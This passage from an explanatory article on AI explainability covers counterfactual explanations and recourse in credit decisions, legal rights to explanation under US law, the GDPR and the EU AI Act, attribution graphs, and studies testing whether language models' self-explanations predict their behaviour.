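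The comparison group can also change the conclusion. Mertes and colleagues found that counterfactuals had a large advantage over heat maps, the only alternative they tested, while Sixt and colleagues found an overall advantage over sorted images so small that it could be due to chance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations of individual predictions didn't significantly improve performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence. A new explanation method should outperform simple alternatives like these before anyone calls it useful.

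Finally, the smallest change may not be the most instructive. Delaney and colleagues showed people handwritten digits and drawings that an AI had misclassified, and asked them to produce their own counterfactuals. People made larger, meaningful changes rather than minimal edits, bringing the image closer to a typical example of the other class. The counterfactuals in the X-ray study also went well beyond the minimum, until the classifier gave the new diagnosis with high confidence, and Mertes and colleagues think this helped non-experts. But people who want to change a decision about themselves prefer smaller changes, since these usually take less effort.

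### What recourse requires

Consider again the bank that gives half a point for every £1,000 of income and two points for every year in the current job. An applicant with £40,000 and three years in the job has 26 points, and the bank requires 28. Two counterfactuals would be enough: £4,000 more income, or one more year in the job. Neither is yet good advice, because recourse has to solve a different problem from the search for the nearest input:

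$$\min_{a\in A(x)} \text{cost}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_a)\ge t$$

$A(x)$ is the set of actions open to this applicant, and $x_a$ is the applicant's record after action $a$, including its side effects. $f$ is the bank's model and $t$ is the number of points it requires.

The set $A(x)$ leaves out impossible actions, such as becoming younger, and it depends on the person. A nurse on a fixed pay scale may be unable to earn £4,000 more, and someone who needs the loan now can't wait a year. The effort a change takes also varies from person to person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) argues that the effort people expect may differ from the distance that a method minimises, and recommends measures of effort that adapt to the user. The paper includes a two-day study with 41 people in realistic credit scenarios.

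The side effects depend on causal relationships that the model doesn't contain. Suppose the applicant follows the first counterfactual by moving to an employer who pays £44,000. Their time in the current job drops to zero, so the score falls from 26 to 22. To reach 28 points straight after changing jobs, they would need to earn £56,000. The counterfactual described the model correctly, but it changed income while holding everything else fixed. To correct for this, the bank would need a reliable causal model of how incomes, jobs and debts affect one another, which it rarely has.

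The advice also has to work if the bank changes its model. Suppose the applicant waits a year, which would give them exactly 28 points under the old model, but the bank has retrained it and now gives 1.5 points per year in the job. The applicant has 26 points and is refused again. Nearest counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to this because they stop right at the threshold. Waiting a year and also earning £4,000 more in the same job would work under both models, but it takes more effort.

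Ranges, like those in the house-price study, give people some room to miss a target, and the formal guarantees of Ignatiev and colleagues allow other features to vary. But both describe only the current model. A bank could solve this problem more simply by promising to honour its advice for a year or two. Even then, similar applicants might get very different advice, since Fokkema and colleagues proved that no method can always provide recourse and also vary smoothly between applicants.

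### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives refused applicants something closer to attribution. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary on the regulation doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may list "length of employment" without adding that it was too short or how long would have been enough.

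The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system, and both work like attribution with a baseline. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

The reason given for a refusal can change depending on which applicant the bank uses for comparison. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns £50,000 and has two years in the job, while the average applicant who just passed earns £36,000 and has five years. The refused applicant has 20 points for income and 6 for time in the job.

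| Compared with | Income | Time in the job | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −5 | +2 | Income |
| Applicants who just passed | +2 | −4 | Length of employment |

Both reasons are accurate, but the applicant learns only one of them and probably doesn't know which comparison the bank used.

Such reasons are more useful for finding errors than for planning what to do next. An applicant who has never missed a payment can contest a notice that cites missed payments. A counterfactual with a higher income might not have revealed the mistake, even if that income would have been enough to get the loan.

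### The European ruling on Dun & Bradstreet

The leading case in the European Union began with a phone contract for 10 euros a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, recounts that an Austrian operator refused a customer known as CK because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. CK wanted to know what had happened, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

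The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that an explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Providing a complex formula is not enough. The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) concludes that companies have to explain the algorithm instead of disclosing it. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

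The court also suggested that an explanation may be adequate if it tells the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the court presented it as one possibility and did not require companies to find the *nearest* counterfactual or show that the person could achieve it. A company could therefore follow the suggestion and still give CK no practical recourse.

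A counterfactual alone probably wouldn't have served CK well, either. Someone refused despite a good credit score may suspect that the company used wrong data or an unreasonable rule. To challenge either, she needs to know which data the company used and how it weighed them, as well as what would have changed the result.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. People can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

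Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply when the decision is solely automated. If a bank employee reviews the score before refusing a loan, the GDPR's rules may therefore not apply, but Article 86 still can. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

On a plain reading, Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but a recent amendment has made its status less clear than it should be. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published a few days before that date, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III won't apply to systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't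 cover it.

However, Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so applicants can't use Article 86 until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too.

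Article 86 also does not specify which kind of explanation an organisation should give. The phrase "main elements of the decision" sounds more like attribution than a counterfactual, but a list of the most important factors might not be "clear and meaningful" to someone who can't tell whether each one counted for or against them.

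## How do the two kinds work for language models?

An image classifier returns one label per photograph, whereas a language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, so each step is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. Both kinds of explanation can therefore treat the score of the next token as a class score.

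For a longer answer, attribution needs a single number that covers all the steps. One option is the probability of the whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Suppose a model reads a passage and answers "Arthur Woolf", with a probability of 0.8 for "Arthur" and then 0.9 for "Woolf", so the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. If deleting one sentence of the passage lowers the two token probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5, the answer's probability falls to 0.05, and occlusion gives the sentence a relevance score of 0.67. This score depends on the answer's wording as well as its content. "It was Woolf" counts as a different answer even though it means the same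 to a reader, and a page of text can be worded in countless ways.

Small changes are also harder to define for text. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word can't change gradually from "good" to "bad". Gradients can still help estimate which swaps are promising, but they extrapolate from tiny changes that no real text can contain, so a program has to test the candidates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of 12 tokens has about 600,000 versions that differ in one token and 165 billion that differ in two. The number of words changed is also a poor measure of the change in meaning. A paraphrase may replace every word and keep the meaning, while deleting only "not" from "The movie is not that bad" ought to flip a rating.

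The closest equivalent to a class prototype is a text that maximises either the score of one next token or the activity of a feature inside the model. A broad category such as "legal advice" has no score to maximise unless researchers first find an internal feature for it.

### Scores for words and sentences

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applies the attribution method MExGen to models that answer questions about a passage. MExGen alters the passage sentence by sentence, records how the probability of the answer changes, and computes approximate Shapley values. It then repeats the procedure for the words of the highest-scoring sentence.

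One question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The highest-scoring sentence names Arthur Woolf as the patent's owner, and the highest-scoring word was "Arthur". The sentence shows where the model found its answer, while the word only repeats half of the answer, although its score may be correct.

### Attribution graphs

Scores for the prompt don't show what happens between the prompt and the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, therefore also give scores to features inside the model. Their method works as follows:

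1. Train a replacement for the model's multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process information at one token position. The replacement consists of up to 30 million learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and most of them are inactive at any time.
2. Run the prompt, and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's. These corrections are called error nodes.
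3. Freeze the attention layers, which move information between tokens, in the state they have for this prompt.
4. Compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the parts that matter little.

The result is an attribution graph. With attention frozen, the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

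Here $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two features. Their product is the bank's "weight times value" again, with a baseline of zero. The contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total input, so completeness holds at every step of the graph.

For the sum 36 + 59, ordinary attribution could show that both numbers mattered, while the graph shows parallel routes to the answer. Some features promote results of roughly the right size, and others encode that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. In another example, the model completes an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for their first letters, which then activate a feature for the output "DAG".

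Several measurements suggest that such graphs leave a large share of the computation unexplained, though no single figure gives that share. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original for only 50 per cent of prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones. The reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for this model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time.

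The corrections make the outputs match exactly, but nothing in the graph explains the corrections. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output led back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39 per cent started at error nodes. Making a graph readable loses more detail. For another acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the share of important inputs it accounted for from 87 to 70 per cent.

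Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. The word "National" had almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by directing attention. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns.

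A graph can also be wrong about the parts it does explain, since the replacement model may compute the same output by different means. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model. The effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions, which is good but allows for many errors. The effects of such changes in the two models were similar one layer later and diverged more with every further layer. An attribution graph is therefore best used to generate hypotheses to test with interventions. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making the graphs, describes them as only "(partially)" revealing the model's steps.

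### Counterfactuals written by search or by another model

There are two usual ways to generate a text counterfactual. A search program can swap keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and check after each swap whether the decision has changed. Alternatively, a second language model can write candidates. These are likely to read better, but the second model serves as the generative prior, so the candidates include only edits that it can generate.

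Either way, running the explained model on the new text shows whether the counterfactual is valid. Minimality is much harder to check. The distance between two texts is easy to measure, but proving that a counterfactual is the nearest one would mean ruling out every closer text.

### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

A language model can also write its own counterfactual. A doctor might ask what would have to be different for the model to predict a low risk of heart disease, and the model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. An early test, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), compared self-written counterfactuals and attributions with the model's behaviour and found that their faithfulness varied greatly between models and datasets.

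Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured minimality exactly. They built three small datasets that contain every possible combination of two to four features. One has all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and the model has to predict whether each person earns more than $50,000. Asking the model about every combination reveals its whole decision boundary and the nearest true counterfactual for every input.

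The researchers then asked seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to change an input to flip their own prediction. In a second version, they asked for the smallest such change. They tested each reply in a fresh conversation so the earlier prediction couldn't influence the new one. Excess distance is how much farther the model's counterfactual lies from the input than the nearest true one, on a scale where 1 is the full width of the dataset.

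| | Any counterfactual | Smallest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies, income data, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Replies that hit a nearest counterfactual, all data | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of o3's valid replies: income | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Excess distance of o3's valid replies: house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Excess distance of o3's valid replies: heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 |

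Without a request for a small change, the models mostly gave answers that were true but useless. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it replied with the largest house in the dataset, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46 per cent of the time. When asked for a small change, the models made edits so small that most no longer flipped the prediction. The low excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look because they cover only valid replies, and a tiny edit is valid mainly when the input was already close to the boundary.

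Mayne and colleagues ruled out some obvious causes. The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, and the boundary was stable enough to find. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed every time.

The more likely cause is that the models don't try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never checked whether its own answer would change, and it often wrote as if it were explaining some other model. Telling it to make such predictions raised the share of valid replies only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. This isn't very surprising, since ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would answer in another conversation.

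All seven models are several generations old, so newer ones may do better, although the study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. Anyone who can query a model can also test its counterfactuals and reject any that don't flip the decision. Those that remain are valid, but the doctor still won't know whether a blood pressure of 125 would have been enough.

### Texts that maximise a score

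Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted feature visualisation to text. They look for the text $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

$f(t)$ is the activity to maximise, and the second term rewards text that a language model predicts well. The search starts from 12 random tokens. It uses the gradient to list promising replacements, tests many versions that each differ in one token, and keeps the best for each of eight values of $\lambda$. After 300 rounds, the results range from fairly readable texts to those with the highest activity.

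When the target was the next token "dog", the researchers had to ban that word because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. One of the more readable results was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", after which "dog" is the most likely token. Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, was 91, compared with about 40 for a typical extract of this length. The text with the highest score began "canine reading Bh triv" and had a perplexity of 18,840.

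Readable results are hard to get for two reasons. Almost all combinations of tokens are gibberish, so a search without a strong reward for fluency ends in gibberish. Changing one token at a time also often leads to a dead end. If a useful word consists of two tokens, swapping either one alone produces nonsense, so the search never reaches the word. The outcome also depends heavily on luck. In 60 runs for the same neuron, the highest activity ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

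The method can still find responses that would be hard to find using a dataset. This neuron responded to "for example" and "i.e.", but also to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie example". At similar levels of fluency, the generated texts activated it more strongly than the best extracts from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. But such phrases were its main trigger only when its activity was above 5. Below that, many unrelated texts activated it, so the generated examples would mislead anyone who took them as typical.

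Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *ContextBench*, with 205 features from sparse autoencoders. The method of Thompson and colleagues activated 95 per cent of the features more strongly than the best examples from a dataset did. It also beat texts written by GPT-4o for 97 per cent of the features, although GPT-4o had seen those examples and a description of the feature. One feature seemed to stand for recent celebrities, but the search showed that famous people from the past activated it even more.

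The comparison counted only texts within a certain range of fluency, but the upper limit corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, which is far from readable. Two improved versions, which let another language model rewrite the candidates from time to time, beat the original on 57 and 60 per cent of the features. Graham and colleagues still consider the texts from such searches not fluent enough for practical use.

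A search can also reach its target in a way that explains little. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the program had to rewrite one sentence so that economists would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". It produced a garbled sentence containing "shingles" and "fever headache", and those words made "rash" more likely in its medical sense.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

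If an explanation captures how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answer to a related question. Hong and Roth used this test to compare attribution with rationales that the models wrote themselves. They tested three small open models, including Llama-3-8B, on 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. They gave GPT-5-mini the first question and the model's answer, and had it predict the model's answer to the second question with and without an explanation. To make the formats comparable, they put the attributions into words, for instance "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the top sentence.

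The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to the share of exactly correct predictions. As a check, DeepSeek-R1 repeated the task for Llama.

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini, three models | DeepSeek-R1, Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Top word | −1.1 to +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Top sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Top sentence and word | +8.1 to +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Top evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 to +2.4 | +0.6 |
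| Rationale written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 | +1.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 | +17.9 |

Step-by-step reasoning ranked first with both predictors. The top sentence's second place is less certain because its advantage over a rationale written afterwards nearly disappeared with DeepSeek-R1.

It is also unclear how much of this benefit comes from explaining the model. The instructions to the predictor included both questions but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes the passage supplies missing facts. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points and the top sentence added 16.9, so the choice of sentence did matter. But Llama's step-by-step reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama itself and an average of 18.2 for predicting the other two models. About three quarters of its benefit therefore seems to come from information about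 the passage, which would help predict any model. The poor result for reworded evidence is also odd, because the rewording kept most of the content. The predictor may simply be responding to the format.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the problem of missing facts by using short descriptions of people, which the predictor sees in full. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why, and the predictor then has to say what the model will predict for a real patient who differs in one or two features. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 such pairs and five predictors. It measures the share of the possible improvement that an explanation achieves:

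$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The models' explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which are gains of 11 to 37 per cent.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that models can't identify their own decision boundaries, because the two tasks are different. An explanation such as "The patient's age was decisive" helps to predict the answer for a much younger patient even if the model can't identify the age at which its answer would change.

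Most of the benefit again doesn't depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family. The difference was consistent across all five model families, so a model's explanations do seem to contain a little information about itself that another model's explanations lack.

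The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer for 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Gains were lowest for such dilemmas, at 6 per cent on average, and highest for predicting diabetes, at 43 per cent.

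*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of this kind overlook randomness, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this matters for two models by calculating the gain of a perfect predictor, which always picks the model's most likely answer. That gain would be 78 per cent for one model and 91 per cent for the other, while the actual gains were about 35 per cent for both, so randomness explains only a minor part of the shortfall. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that asking a model to explain itself can change how well it does the task, whereas attribution leaves the prompt unchanged.

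People benefit less from a language model's explanations than other language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car (the original question said "a car"). Seeing GPT-4's own explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance with about 700 questions, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. On the same kind of task, two language models improved by about 30 and 15 percentage points, with the larger gain for the weaker model.
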